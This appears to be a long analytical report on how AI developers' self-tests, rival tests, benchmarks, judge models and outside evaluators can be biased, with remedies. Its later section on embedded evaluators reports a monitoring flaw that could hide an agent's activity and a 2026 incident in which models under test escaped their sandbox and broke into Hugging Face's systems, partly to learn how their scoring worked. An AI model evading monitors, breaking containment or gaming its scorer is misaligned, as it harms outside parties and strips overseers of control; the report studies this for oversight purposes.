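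OpenAI also tested Claude regularly for its own use. Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation* quotes a Wired report that OpenAI connected Claude to its internal tools and gave it safety-related prompts on subjects such as self-harm, defamation and child sexual abuse material. OpenAI compared the answers with those of its own models and made adjustments. A company that tests a rival's model for this purpose wants accurate results because it acts on them, but it has little reason to publish them.

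On 1 August 2025, between the joint tests and the publication of their results, Anthropic announced that it had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports Anthropic's explanation that OpenAI's technical staff had broken its terms of service by using its coding tools ahead of GPT-5's launch. OpenAI replied that testing other companies' systems was standard industry practice and that its own API remained open to Anthropic. Both companies described the dispute as unrelated to the joint tests, according to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*.

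Anthropic promised that OpenAI could still use Claude for benchmarking and safety evaluations, but the dispute showed that a developer can test a competitor's closed model only on the competitor's terms. Anthropic decides what counts as a safety evaluation, and testers who might lose access have a reason to be tactful. This would tend to soften the findings that rivals publish, though there is no direct evidence that it softened OpenAI's.

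A developer can copy a competitor's own figures, as Anthropic mostly does in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1. This avoids the problem of access, and it means the developer that knows the model best ran the test, rather than a rival using an unfamiliar set-up. But the copied figures carry over any bias in the competitor's self-test and add no independent check.

### Attempts to repeat the exercise in 2026

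By the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic had different views on joint testing. Zeff (2025) reported in *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* that OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba wanted more of it. Bowman and colleagues expected joint testing to remain a small part of Anthropic's work because it took so much organising and required expertise in unfamiliar models. They thought publishing test materials for anyone to use would be easier to scale.

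The idea returned in July 2026, when Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer xAI, proposed that competitors get a week or two to examine each new model before its release. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* quotes his argument that "competitors can keep each other honest". This would go well beyond existing practice, since members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, share information about threats but not their unreleased models. In September Musk extended the proposal to three or four Chinese companies but conceded that xAI's competitors had not accepted it, according to La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos*. Musk also has an interest in the plan, which would give xAI an early look at every competitor's next model.

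OpenAI and Anthropic had meanwhile discussed a second round of testing each other's models. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* describes a legally binding agreement under which each company would test the other's commercial models through the API and keep none of the data. The agreement would not have covered unreleased models, according to a Chinese summary of the same news, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*.

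Accounts differ on whether the companies abandoned the deal. Mint and Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, described the talks as ongoing in late September. Both relied on The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*, whose headline is in the past tense, and the Chinese summary places the discussions with lawyers "earlier this year". Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, repeats a podcast's summary that the companies abandoned the deal "for unknown reasons". This account is third-hand, but it fits the other evidence better than the reports of ongoing talks do. Neither company appears to have published a second round of results by early December 2026.

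Ehsan guesses that such a deal might fail because a company that lets a competitor search for weaknesses gives away commercial secrets, and because the competitor could train a cheaper model on the answers it collects (distillation). The ban on keeping data was presumably meant to prevent this. Depending on its wording, though, it might also have stopped testers from keeping the conversations that others would need to check their findings.

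Legal liability may be a bigger obstacle. If a competitor warns of a danger and the developer releases the model anyway, the warning becomes evidence in any later lawsuit. Musk has argued that the liability "would be enormous" and that this would make developers listen. Ehsan sees the liability as a reason for developers to stay out of voluntary schemes, because they can avoid receiving such warnings by not letting competitors test their models. Ehsan expects that only a rule binding every developer would work.

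If a warning can delay a competitor's launch, every developer has a reason to raise one. A regulator that blocked a release after every warning would block many safe models, so someone without a competing product would have to check the warnings first.

Developers cooperated more in 2026, but mainly on common standards. Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* that OpenAI said in September it had been working with Google and Anthropic for several weeks. The three also planned a joint Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. It would support third-party testing before release and accredit auditors, but its planners had not decided whether it would test models itself, as 李 (2026) reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*.

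Competition law poses a risk to all such arrangements. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* describes a lawsuit accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow the improvement of their products. On 29 September six companies, including those four, signed a White House accord that commits them to regular meetings on safety, which might offer them some legal protection. The accord also commits each company to an independent external assessment of its safety practices, but it has no provision for competitors to test one another's models.

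OpenAI has since turned to outside evaluators for those assessments. In November it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Depending on the assessment, these evaluators may see source code, training data and unreleased models, which is far more access than the abandoned deal would have given Anthropic.

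## How benchmarks and AI judges can favour the developer that runs them

A developer can make its model look better than it is without misreporting anything, because running a test involves many choices that change the score. Some of these choices are deliberate, while others arise because a developer knows its own model best, as with the set-up problems that OpenAI and Anthropic admitted in their joint exercise.

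### Developers' scores and independent reruns

On a simple test, developers' reported scores closely match independent reruns. Epoch AI, a research institute, compared reported GPQA Diamond scores with its own reruns for eight developers' models from 2023 to 2025. The reported scores ranged from 2.7 points below the rerun to 2.8 points above it, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Seven of the scores were reported by the developers themselves, while Mistral's came from a third party. Six of those seven were higher than the rerun, and the average excess was about one point. This may reflect a slight upward bias, but it could easily be chance.

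Because GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice test of 198 questions, it leaves a tester fewer choices than coding tests do. For *dQwen3.5* (2026), the developers of a new language model retested four competing models under one set-up. Across 18 results, the typical gap from the published score was about 2 points, but two coding results differed by about 13. One competitor, Dream-7B, scored 57.9% in its own developers' report and 44.5% in the retest. *dQwen3.5* attributes the large gaps to differences in how the original test scripts generated or processed answers. The developers were testing their rivals' models, but they published both sets of scores.

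### Choosing the tests

Even if every score is accurate, a developer can choose tests on which its model does well. In April 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. The model was about level with American models released two months earlier on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, but on CAISI's own set it was level with GPT-5, then eight months old. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA Diamond score, so the six-month difference probably reflects the choice of tests more than inflated results. V4 Pro beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on all three of CAISI's mathematics tests, but scored 44% to Opus's 60% on PortBench, an unpublished programming test that CAISI built.

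CAISI committed to its tests in advance, so it could not drop any after seeing the results. It could still have chosen tests it expected to suit American models. The Decoder suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and notes that independent measurements show a steady gap between the two countries' models, while CAISI's show a widening one.

A developer can also gain a subtler advantage by building a test around failures it has already fixed. Suppose it finds 50 prompts that make its model misbehave, trains the model until it handles them, and then publishes the prompts as a safety benchmark. Its own model will pass nearly all of them. A rival's model with just as many weaknesses overall may fail many, because nobody trained it on those prompts. No published study seems to have measured how large this advantage is, and the DeepSeek comparison is the closest measured case. The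 effect reverses when the developer hasn't yet fixed the failures, which is why some of OpenAI's tests probably favoured Claude in the joint exercise. Somebody else could measure the advantage fairly simply by writing new prompts of the same kind and seeing how far the developer's score falls.

### Elicitation and number of attempts

Developers know how to get the best results from their own models. In coding tests, scores depend heavily on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step. Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold alone changed scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. The Chinese developer MiniMax reported that its model scored 23 percentage points higher on another benchmark, tau-bench, through MiniMax's own interface than through the standard one. A rival that tested every model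 through the standard interface would have understated MiniMax's result, even though it treated all the models alike.

The computing resources used to run a benchmark can also affect scores. A strict memory limit can stop a program that would otherwise have succeeded, so Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, with six different resource allocations. According to a summary in gu-log's *Anthropic Exposes AI Benchmarks' Dirty Secret* (2026), the gap between scores could reach 6%, and Anthropic advised readers to be sceptical of leads below 3 points unless the testers had documented and matched their settings.

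Testers can also give a model more time or more attempts. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*, OpenAI announced in December 2024 that its o3 model had solved 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics. When Epoch AI, which created FrontierMath, tested o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%. Epoch AI, quoted by BusinessGhana, said that OpenAI may have used a better scaffold or more computing per problem, or that the difference may have come from using another subset of the problems. OpenAI's December results had also included a lower figure that matched Epoch AI's, but headlines reported the higher one.

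The number of attempts can even reverse a ranking. Suppose two developers each test the same two models on the same 100 harmful prompts. Model A always complies with 10 of the prompts and always refuses the other 90. Model B has a 5% chance of complying on each attempt at any prompt. The developers count a prompt as a failure if the model complies at least once.

| Attempts per prompt | Model A's failures | Model B's failures |
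|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% |
| 3 | 10% | 14% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% |

The number of times a developer tries each prompt can change which model looks safer. If model B fails half as often as model A with one attempt per prompt, but A fails a quarter as often as B with ten, each developer can run the test that favours its own model, treat both models identically and report the result accurately. Ten attempts are the better guide to what a determined attacker could achieve, while one is closer to what an ordinary user would experience after asking a bad question once.

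### Publishing the best of many variants

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, ranks models by users' votes. A user types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The leaderboard uses these votes to estimate a strength π for each model, so that model i should beat model j with probability π<sub>i</sub> ÷ (π<sub>i</sub> + π<sub>j</sub>), and converts these strengths into scores.

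Singh, Nan and colleagues found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that Chatbot Arena let some developers privately test many unreleased variants of a model and publish only the best score. For January to March 2025, they counted 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. They found none from academic laboratories.

Each score is an estimate from a limited number of votes, so the highest of several scores is probably a lucky one. Singh and colleagues showed this by submitting two identical copies of a model without telling the organisers. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The gap was ordinary noise, since each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, but a developer that published only the higher score would have passed those four models by luck. If those margins are 95% intervals, the best of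 27 identical copies would score roughly 20 points too high on average. Real variants also differ in quality, which gives a developer a wider range of scores to choose from. For example, two versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

Singh and colleagues could not see the scores of Meta's private variants, so they showed that Meta could have benefited but not how much it gained. Several of the researchers, including the lead authors, worked for Cohere, which builds competing models and had asked the organisers why its own appeared so rarely in users' comparisons. They disclose this. Their result with identical copies is statistically expected, no matter who runs the experiment.

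If a developer ran a noisy safety test on 20 candidate versions and released the one with the best score, that score would overstate how safe the model is, much as selective publication overstates how well a drug works. Retesting the chosen version on new prompts would remove the error.

### Training on material close to the test

Developers whose models appear on Chatbot Arena receive users' prompts, which they can use in training. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the leaderboard's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received 30%. To measure the effect of training on this data, they trained three copies of a small model that differed only in the share of their training data that came from the leaderboard. They compared each copy with a fixed opponent on difficult prompts from the leaderboard, using a judge model in place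 of human voters. The copy trained with no leaderboard data won 23.5% of its comparisons, the copy with 30% won 42.7%, and the copy with 70% won 49.9%. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, did not improve (66.5% with no leaderboard data and 65.9% with the most), so the gain seems to have been specific to that kind of prompt.

Developers seldom state how much of their training material overlaps with a test. *Made in Hungary* (2026) describes an exception, the Hungarian model ChatPULI. Its developers reported training it on 7,344 prompts from HuLU, a Hungarian benchmark, and said this explained part of its improvement.

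FrontierMath caused more controversy because OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI announced it in November 2024 without naming its funder, and disclosed OpenAI's role only around the time OpenAI announced o3 the following month. Fortune (2025) called the affair "a bit of a benchmarking scandal" and advised readers to scrutinise OpenAI's next release.

Epoch AI's reply, *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned the 300 core problems. OpenAI could see the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to 50 that Epoch AI was setting aside for independent testing. Epoch AI had needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding publicly, but it had been free to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was sponsoring the work. It admitted that many of them hadn't known.

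An earlier reply in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* mentions only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. According to The Decoder, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but wrote that Epoch AI "can't vouch for it" until it tests o3 on the reserved problems.

The later score of 10% makes heavy training on the solutions unlikely, because OpenAI had access to most of them and a model that had memorised them should have done far better. Subtler help would be harder to rule out, such as using the problems to decide what other mathematics to train on. In April 2026 Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) still carried a notice that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had exclusive access to part of it.

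### Judge models and self-preference

Many safety tests produce long answers that no simple rule can score, so testers grade them with judge models, as Anthropic did with Claude in the joint exercise. A judge model shows self-preference if it rates its own answers more highly than they deserve. This is hard to measure because the best model in a group should rate its own answers highest.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, separated a model's preference for its own answers from the quality of those answers by having different judges rank the same answer. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese Qwen family each answered 620 medical questions from doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model had written them. For each answer, the researchers took the average rank from the seven other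 judges and subtracted the rank given by the model that wrote it. Because all the judges ranked the same answer, its quality cancels out.

All eight AI judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did. The difference averaged 1.22 places and ranged from 0.32 to 2.94. It was largest for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the other judges ranked them at about 4.7. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99% of its competitors' and favoured itself by 0.97 places, but its high ranking was mostly justified because the other judges usually ranked it first too.

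Revealing which model had written each answer slightly reduced self-preference, by 0.09 places, so the judges were probably responding more to a familiar style or kind of reasoning than to a name. A panel of AI judges can still be wrong about medicine, and Ansari and colleagues had not finished comparing the rankings with physicians' opinions. They therefore could not establish whether Sol or the other seven judges ranked the answers more accurately.

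A judge that cannot tell which of two answers is better will sometimes pick its own by chance, which can look like self-preference. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) collected cases in which a judge's own answer was worse than a competitor's and measured how likely the judge was to vote for it anyway. They then repeated the measurement with the judge's answer replaced by another model's equally poor answer to the same question. If the judge was just as likely to vote for the replacement, it was not favouring itself.

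On average, this comparison accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, but the models differed widely. On one set of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a 54% chance of winning, and 20 percentage points of that remained after the comparison, while nothing remained for Llama 3.1 70B. Most of the models were older and smaller than those in Ansari and colleagues' study, and larger models tended to show more self-preference.

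Confusion cannot explain Sol's result, the most extreme in that study. A judge that ranked eight answers at random would place its own at 4.5 on average. The other judges placed Sol's answers close to that, so ranking at random would hardly have helped Sol. It would have helped the weakest model, Qwen 3.8 27B, because the other judges placed its answers at about 7, and it could account for Qwen's whole gap of 0.32 places.

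*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had judges grade selections instead of generated text, which removed writing style from the test. Self-preference disappeared when the judges were not told who had made each selection. But labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, whether or not the label was true. Hiding authorship is therefore a sensible precaution, but it won't remove a preference for a familiar style.

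### The case against a developer's own judge

In *aipsy-judge*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) argue that a developer's judge model shares the blind spots of the models it grades, because the same company trained both. They had one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google grade 3,000 messages that models from the same three companies had written in simulated mental-health, companionship and coaching conversations. On a scale of 0 to 5, Google's Gemini scored its own company's messages 0.99 points higher than the other two judges did. The judges from OpenAI and Anthropic each scored their own company's messages 0.12 points lower than the other two did.

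These figures are misleading, because Gemini was generous to everyone and Claude was harsh. The averages in *aipsy-judge* make it possible to allow for this by comparing how each judge treated its own company's messages with how it treated the rest:

| Judge | Own company's messages, relative to the other judges' scores | Other companies' messages, relative to the other judges' scores | Difference |
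|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini (Google) | +1.0 | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| Claude (Anthropic) | −0.1 | −0.9 | +0.8 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | −0.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 |

More than half of Gemini's apparent self-preference came from its leniency towards all messages, and Claude favoured its own company's messages more than Gemini favoured its own. Claude's preference may not be bias either. Claude was especially harsh on Gemini's messages, but every judge, including Gemini, scored those messages below its own average, so they may have been worse than the others.

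Keeman and Keeman have better evidence of blind spots. Claude marked 31% of responses to users in crisis as failures, while Gemini marked 10%. A psychologist who graded a sample thought that all three judges often scored hollow, flattering warmth as empathy. If judges from three competing companies share a fault, choosing a different company's judge won't correct it.

Keeman and Keeman are promoting their own judge model as an alternative. They trained it to follow scores that they had adjusted using ratings from the psychologist, who works for their laboratory and helped design the test. They acknowledge that their judge beats the commercial ones "by construction", since they built the target they measured it against. That target is also a weighted blend of the three commercial judges' scores, so their judge is less independent of the developers than they suggest. They concede that it cannot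 fully correct the shared fault on empathy.

### Remedies that outsiders can check

Most developers could start by publishing their settings. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models and found that developers had rerun the competing models under a single set-up in only eight. In 22, they had copied some or all of their comparison scores from other reports. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) examined 213 published results for GPT-5 and found that 95% omitted the maximum answer length, the temperature (which controls how much the model's answers vary), or both. GPT-5's published scores on one mathematics benchmark ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%.

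Common settings would make such scores easier to compare, and Epoch AI already documents its settings and keeps them consistent across models. But a common set-up can handicap a model that needs a different one, as MiniMax's 23 points show. A developer comparing its model with a rival's could run both under a standard set-up, then run each again under the set-up its own developer recommends. For dangerous abilities, someone other than the model's developer could choose the second set-up. The developer making the comparison could then publish all four scores with the number of attempts. Singh and colleagues would also require leaderboards to publish the score of every variant and limit how many a developer can test at once.

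Publishing the test items lets outsiders look for questions that suit one model. A tester that needs to keep its questions secret can publish only a sample, as Epoch AI does with FrontierMath. Outsiders can then write similar questions, and a model that does much worse on these than on the original test probably had some advantage on the original.

Ansari and colleagues recommend using judges from several model families. A tester can also ignore each judge's scores for models made by that judge's developer. Keeman and Keeman warn that averaging the judges' scores can hide a serious failure if one judge is too lenient, so a tester should publish each judge's scores separately. Readers can then see whether the ranking depends on the judge.

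Several AI judges can still share a fault, so relevant experts need to grade a random sample of the answers without knowing which model wrote them. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, whose authors are promoting their own method, reports that judge models calibrated against experts' grades did much better than uncalibrated ones at assessing the quality of news sources.

The human-graded sample has to include enough answers from each model to show whether the judge's errors favour one of them, since those errors can reverse a ranking, while errors that affect every model equally usually leave the order unchanged. If people grade 200 answers from each model and disagree with the judge on about 10% of them, each error rate will have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. A sample of that size can detect the difference if a judge wrongly passes 5% of its own company's answers and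 20% of a rival's, but not if it wrongly passes 9% and 11%.

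## How independent outside evaluators are

Many remedies for bias in developers' tests of their own and rivals' models require someone who builds no competing model to choose the settings, write new questions or repeat the test. Outside evaluators meet that condition, but they usually still depend on the developer in other ways.

### How evaluators depend on developers

Until laws such as the one Illinois will apply from 2028 take effect, a developer usually decides whether to have an outside evaluator and which one. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with the market for credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that failed to get the top rating from one agency could try another. This gave the agencies a reason to be lenient, and their ratings stopped reflecting the real risk. The comparison shows how such a market rewards leniency,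 but it is not evidence that any AI developer has chosen an evaluator to get a favorable result.

Developers can also choose when to invite an evaluator. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) warn in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that a developer may be more willing to commission a one-off review when it expects good results than when it most needs scrutiny.

Evaluators handle payment in different ways. SecureBio asks some for-profit companies to cover the cost of its tests, runs other tests without charge, and discloses in each public report whether it had funding. It refuses funding that depends on the results. This removes the most direct pressure, but an evaluator may still want to win the next contract. Koivula and Tlaie call the present funding arrangements unsustainable.

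Free access creates a similar dependence. Adan and colleagues count a charitable grant as a resource the evaluator controls, but computing credits as only partly under its control, because the provider can withdraw them. They also argue that freedom to publish doesn't make an evaluator independent if it can't repeat its tests or keep testing later models. Developers also control the timetable. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release.

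Evaluators often know developers' staff. Kalkar and colleagues cite research that found "much cultural or social entanglement" between the two groups, which often share professional networks and ideas about which AI risks matter. An evaluator may therefore soften criticism of friends or overlook the same things they do. One remedy is a cooling-off period before evaluators can take a job with a developer they have assessed. Some senior US bank examiners, for example, must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they examined. Charnock and colleagues argue against excluding everyone with past connections to a developer, because so few people have the necessary expertise.

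### Who controls the report

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that external evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI agreed that assessors should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. One person said that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

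Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and what they published. For new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides established a working relationship. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice is to redact confidential information, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

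The sources are anonymous, but Anthropic's reply confirms part of what they said, since a right to approve reports is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise. OpenAI's reply doesn't specify who decides what is confidential. According to a contract that Reuters saw, developers can already bar some evaluators from publishing confidential information without consent. Another person, who knew of past dealings with the companies, said that information the companies consider crucial intellectual property may also be needed to judge a model's risk.

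The harm from such control depends on whether the developer can block a report or change what it says. Take the hypothetical neutral tester from the odds calculation, whose clean report lowers the chance of a flaw from 20% to 5%. Suppose the developer blocks half of the unfavourable reports but cannot alter any. The clean reports that appear are as reliable as before. If readers know that a review took place and no report follows, they should treat the silence as an unfavourable report and raise the chance of a flaw to 67%.

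If the developer can edit reports and turns half of the unfavourable ones into clean ones, a clean report leaves a 14% chance of a flaw. No report is missing, so readers would not be alerted by a gap.

Charnock and colleagues discuss an exit clause that would let a developer stop a review from being published but require disclosure of its purpose and dates. They recommend against letting developers block findings, since the public would learn only that a review had happened. But if a developer insists on some control, an exit clause probably does less damage than a right to approve the wording. It works best with a fixed deadline, so that readers can tell a blocked report from a late one.

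### Evaluators inside the company

METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer in March 2026. A METR staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents, models that carry out tasks with some autonomy. METR found that changing a single setting could hide an agent's activity from the monitoring, a flaw it described as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Anthropic fixed another fault METR found in less than 24 hours. An evaluator sending prompts through a public interface would have been unlikely to find either fault.

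A second assessment followed an incident in July 2026, when models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigate, and both sides published accounts. As Charnock and colleagues summarise them, OpenAI's account described gaps in its cyber protections and monitoring, while METR and Redwood also examined why the models had behaved as they did. They found that one of the main motives was a drive to understand how the test's scoring program worked. The two accounts are compatible, but a reader who saw only the explanation about weak containment might think that stronger barriers would solve the whole problem.

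The investigators had limited access. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They could not query the model involved. They had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

OpenAI also had the right to redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms. METR and Redwood said they had changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, but that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They stood by their findings. They also said that worry about deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

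That admission is better evidence of dependence than any general argument about incentives, especially as METR takes no fees from developers. It also went against METR's interest, because it gives readers a reason to trust METR's own report less. It doesn't show that the conclusions were wrong, and METR and Redwood published the limits on their access.

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator under its new commitment is Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business. When Anthropic announced the choice in September, what evaluators could see and how they would report were still under discussion. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. Accenture also promotes Anthropic's tools, a potential conflict that the companies' press releases did not mention, according to NPR.

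Charnock and colleagues say that an embedded evaluator should avoid significant commercial ties to the developer it assesses, a view that draws on conditions set by the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. Whether Accenture meets that condition depends on how much its partnership with Anthropic is worth. A large consulting firm can survive losing an evaluation contract more easily than a small nonprofit, but Accenture would also be risking its other business with Anthropic. Anthropic also has the right to approve Faculty's reports if it counts Faculty as a new evaluator. A favourable report from Faculty warrants caution until the companies publish the terms.

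### What developers have to protect

Developers have reasonable arguments for keeping some control. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), which represents them, says a developer's internal teams should assess what a model can do and whether its safeguards are adequate, with outside assessments complementing their work where appropriate. The Forum has an obvious interest in this arrangement, but employees know things that outside evaluators don't. METR needed detailed knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure to find its most surprising flaw, and METR and Redwood had to ask OpenAI how it had put together the datasets they were analysing. This is a good reason to give evaluators more time and contact with staff, but a weaker reason to let the developer approve what they write.

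Protecting confidential information is a more serious problem. An embedded evaluator may overhear conversations about unrelated projects or learn how engineers solve a difficult problem, and redacting a report can't make the evaluator forget it. Reuters reports that developers fear evaluators will carry such knowledge to competitors. A public report could also show attackers where a company's security is weak.

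Legal risk may deter developers from inviting outside evaluators, as it may deter them from accepting tests by rivals. Charnock and colleagues cite a case in which a US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach.

Other industries protect secrets by controlling what inspectors can take away. A developer can give evaluators company laptops, log what they look at and check their notes before they leave. Charnock and colleagues suggest that, with a strict enough cooling-off period, evaluators could be less likely to pass secrets to a competitor than the developer's own employees, who may be free to join one directly. Technology can help with some tests. MINT Research reports that the two sides in AVERI's pilot test of Gemini used redacted code and hardware attestation, a way to prove what software a computer is running.

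However, some of the protections that developers and evaluators discussed in October would weaken the assessments. One was to have employees watch embedded teams, but staff may be less willing to admit a problem when a colleague is in the room. Another was to stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. If that applied to whole organisations, an evaluator could work with only one developer at a time and would have much more to lose by annoying it. A large enough evaluator could instead keep a separate team for each developer.

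SecureBio's redaction rules show that a developer can protect its secrets without controlling the findings. The developer sees the report in advance and can identify confidential business information, but it has no authority to remove results for being unfavourable. If SecureBio redacts anything, it states whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions. An objection to that statement would be hard to justify, because the statement reveals no secrets.

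### An experiment with pollution auditors

No one seems to have tested whether AI evaluators report differently when someone other than the developer chooses and pays them. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a large field experiment that tested this with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India. Heavily polluting factories there had to submit a yearly audit from a private firm that they chose and paid. The experiment, run with the state regulator, changed the rules for about half of 473 factories.

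The old system already had several of the safeguards that people now propose for AI. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit cost around 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant, and factories paid an average of about 24,000 (roughly $480), so auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

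Duflo and colleagues changed four things for the treatment group:

- **Choice:** They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- **Payment:** Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- **Checking:** Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically within about ten days.
- **Accuracy pay:** In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

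The colleges also repeated some readings at factories under the old rules, which showed how unreliable the ordinary audits were. Auditors reported that 7% of those factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air, but 59% exceeded it in the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, 29% of auditors' readings falsely showed a factory within the limit. Under the new rules, that share fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

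Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time. Comparing each firm's audits under the two sets of rules gave similar results, so the improvement did not come from more honest firms joining the scheme. Factories in the treatment group also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest factories reduced it most.

An auditor's report that a reading was legal became much stronger evidence under the new rules. If auditors never reported a legal reading as illegal, the published figures imply that 44% of readings under the old rules were really over the limit. A reading that an auditor reported as legal still had a 34% chance of being over it, so the regulator learned very little from the report. Under the new rules, 39% of readings were over the limit, but only 8% of those that auditors reported as legal were.

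These numbers don't carry over directly to AI. Many of Gujarat's auditors seem to have made up readings, and there is no sign that AI evaluators do this. AI evaluators are more likely to test too narrowly or soften their wording, and repeating a measurement wouldn't reveal either problem. Gujarat's regulator could also shut down factories, and in the year before the experiment it cut off water or electricity to about 10% of them. Factories therefore had a strong reason to respond to accurate audits, whereas an AI developer that dislikes an evaluator's terms can usually decline the evaluation.

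Randomly assigning evaluators is also harder in AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the first year of the experiment, all taking the same standard measurements. Few organisations can test what a model knows about dangerous biology, and those that can may be unable to test its hacking skills.

Repeat checks would be easy for some AI tests and difficult for others. A second evaluator can rerun a fixed set of prompts on the same version of a model more cheaply than a college can send technicians to a factory. But internal monitoring systems change constantly, so a second evaluator might not find the same flaw a month later. Paying evaluators for accuracy could even do harm if accuracy were measured by agreement with a second evaluator, because those who searched harder and found a flaw that others had missed would earn less.

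Duflo and colleagues cannot separate the effects of the four changes, although they have some non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped. They argue that the changes support one another. A factory could still bribe a better-paid auditor if nobody checked the auditor's work, and auditors whose work was checked would still benefit from a reputation for leniency if they were not randomly assigned. They also warn that the results may not apply in other sectors. The experiment is most useful for AI because it shows that the same audit firms reported more truthfully when their incentives changed, so the good character of today's evaluators does not remove the need for sound terms of engagement.

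### Designs proposed for AI

Four sets of rules for outside evaluators were under discussion in 2026. Charnock and colleagues set out terms for embedded assessments, and Brundage and colleagues describe a system for auditing frontier AI. Kalkar and colleagues propose independent verification organisations, which would be licensed to check AI systems against set requirements. The fourth, the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard, is voluntary and already in use. SecureBio, which helped write the standard, has published how it applies the rules.

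| Design | Payment | Conflicts of interest | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
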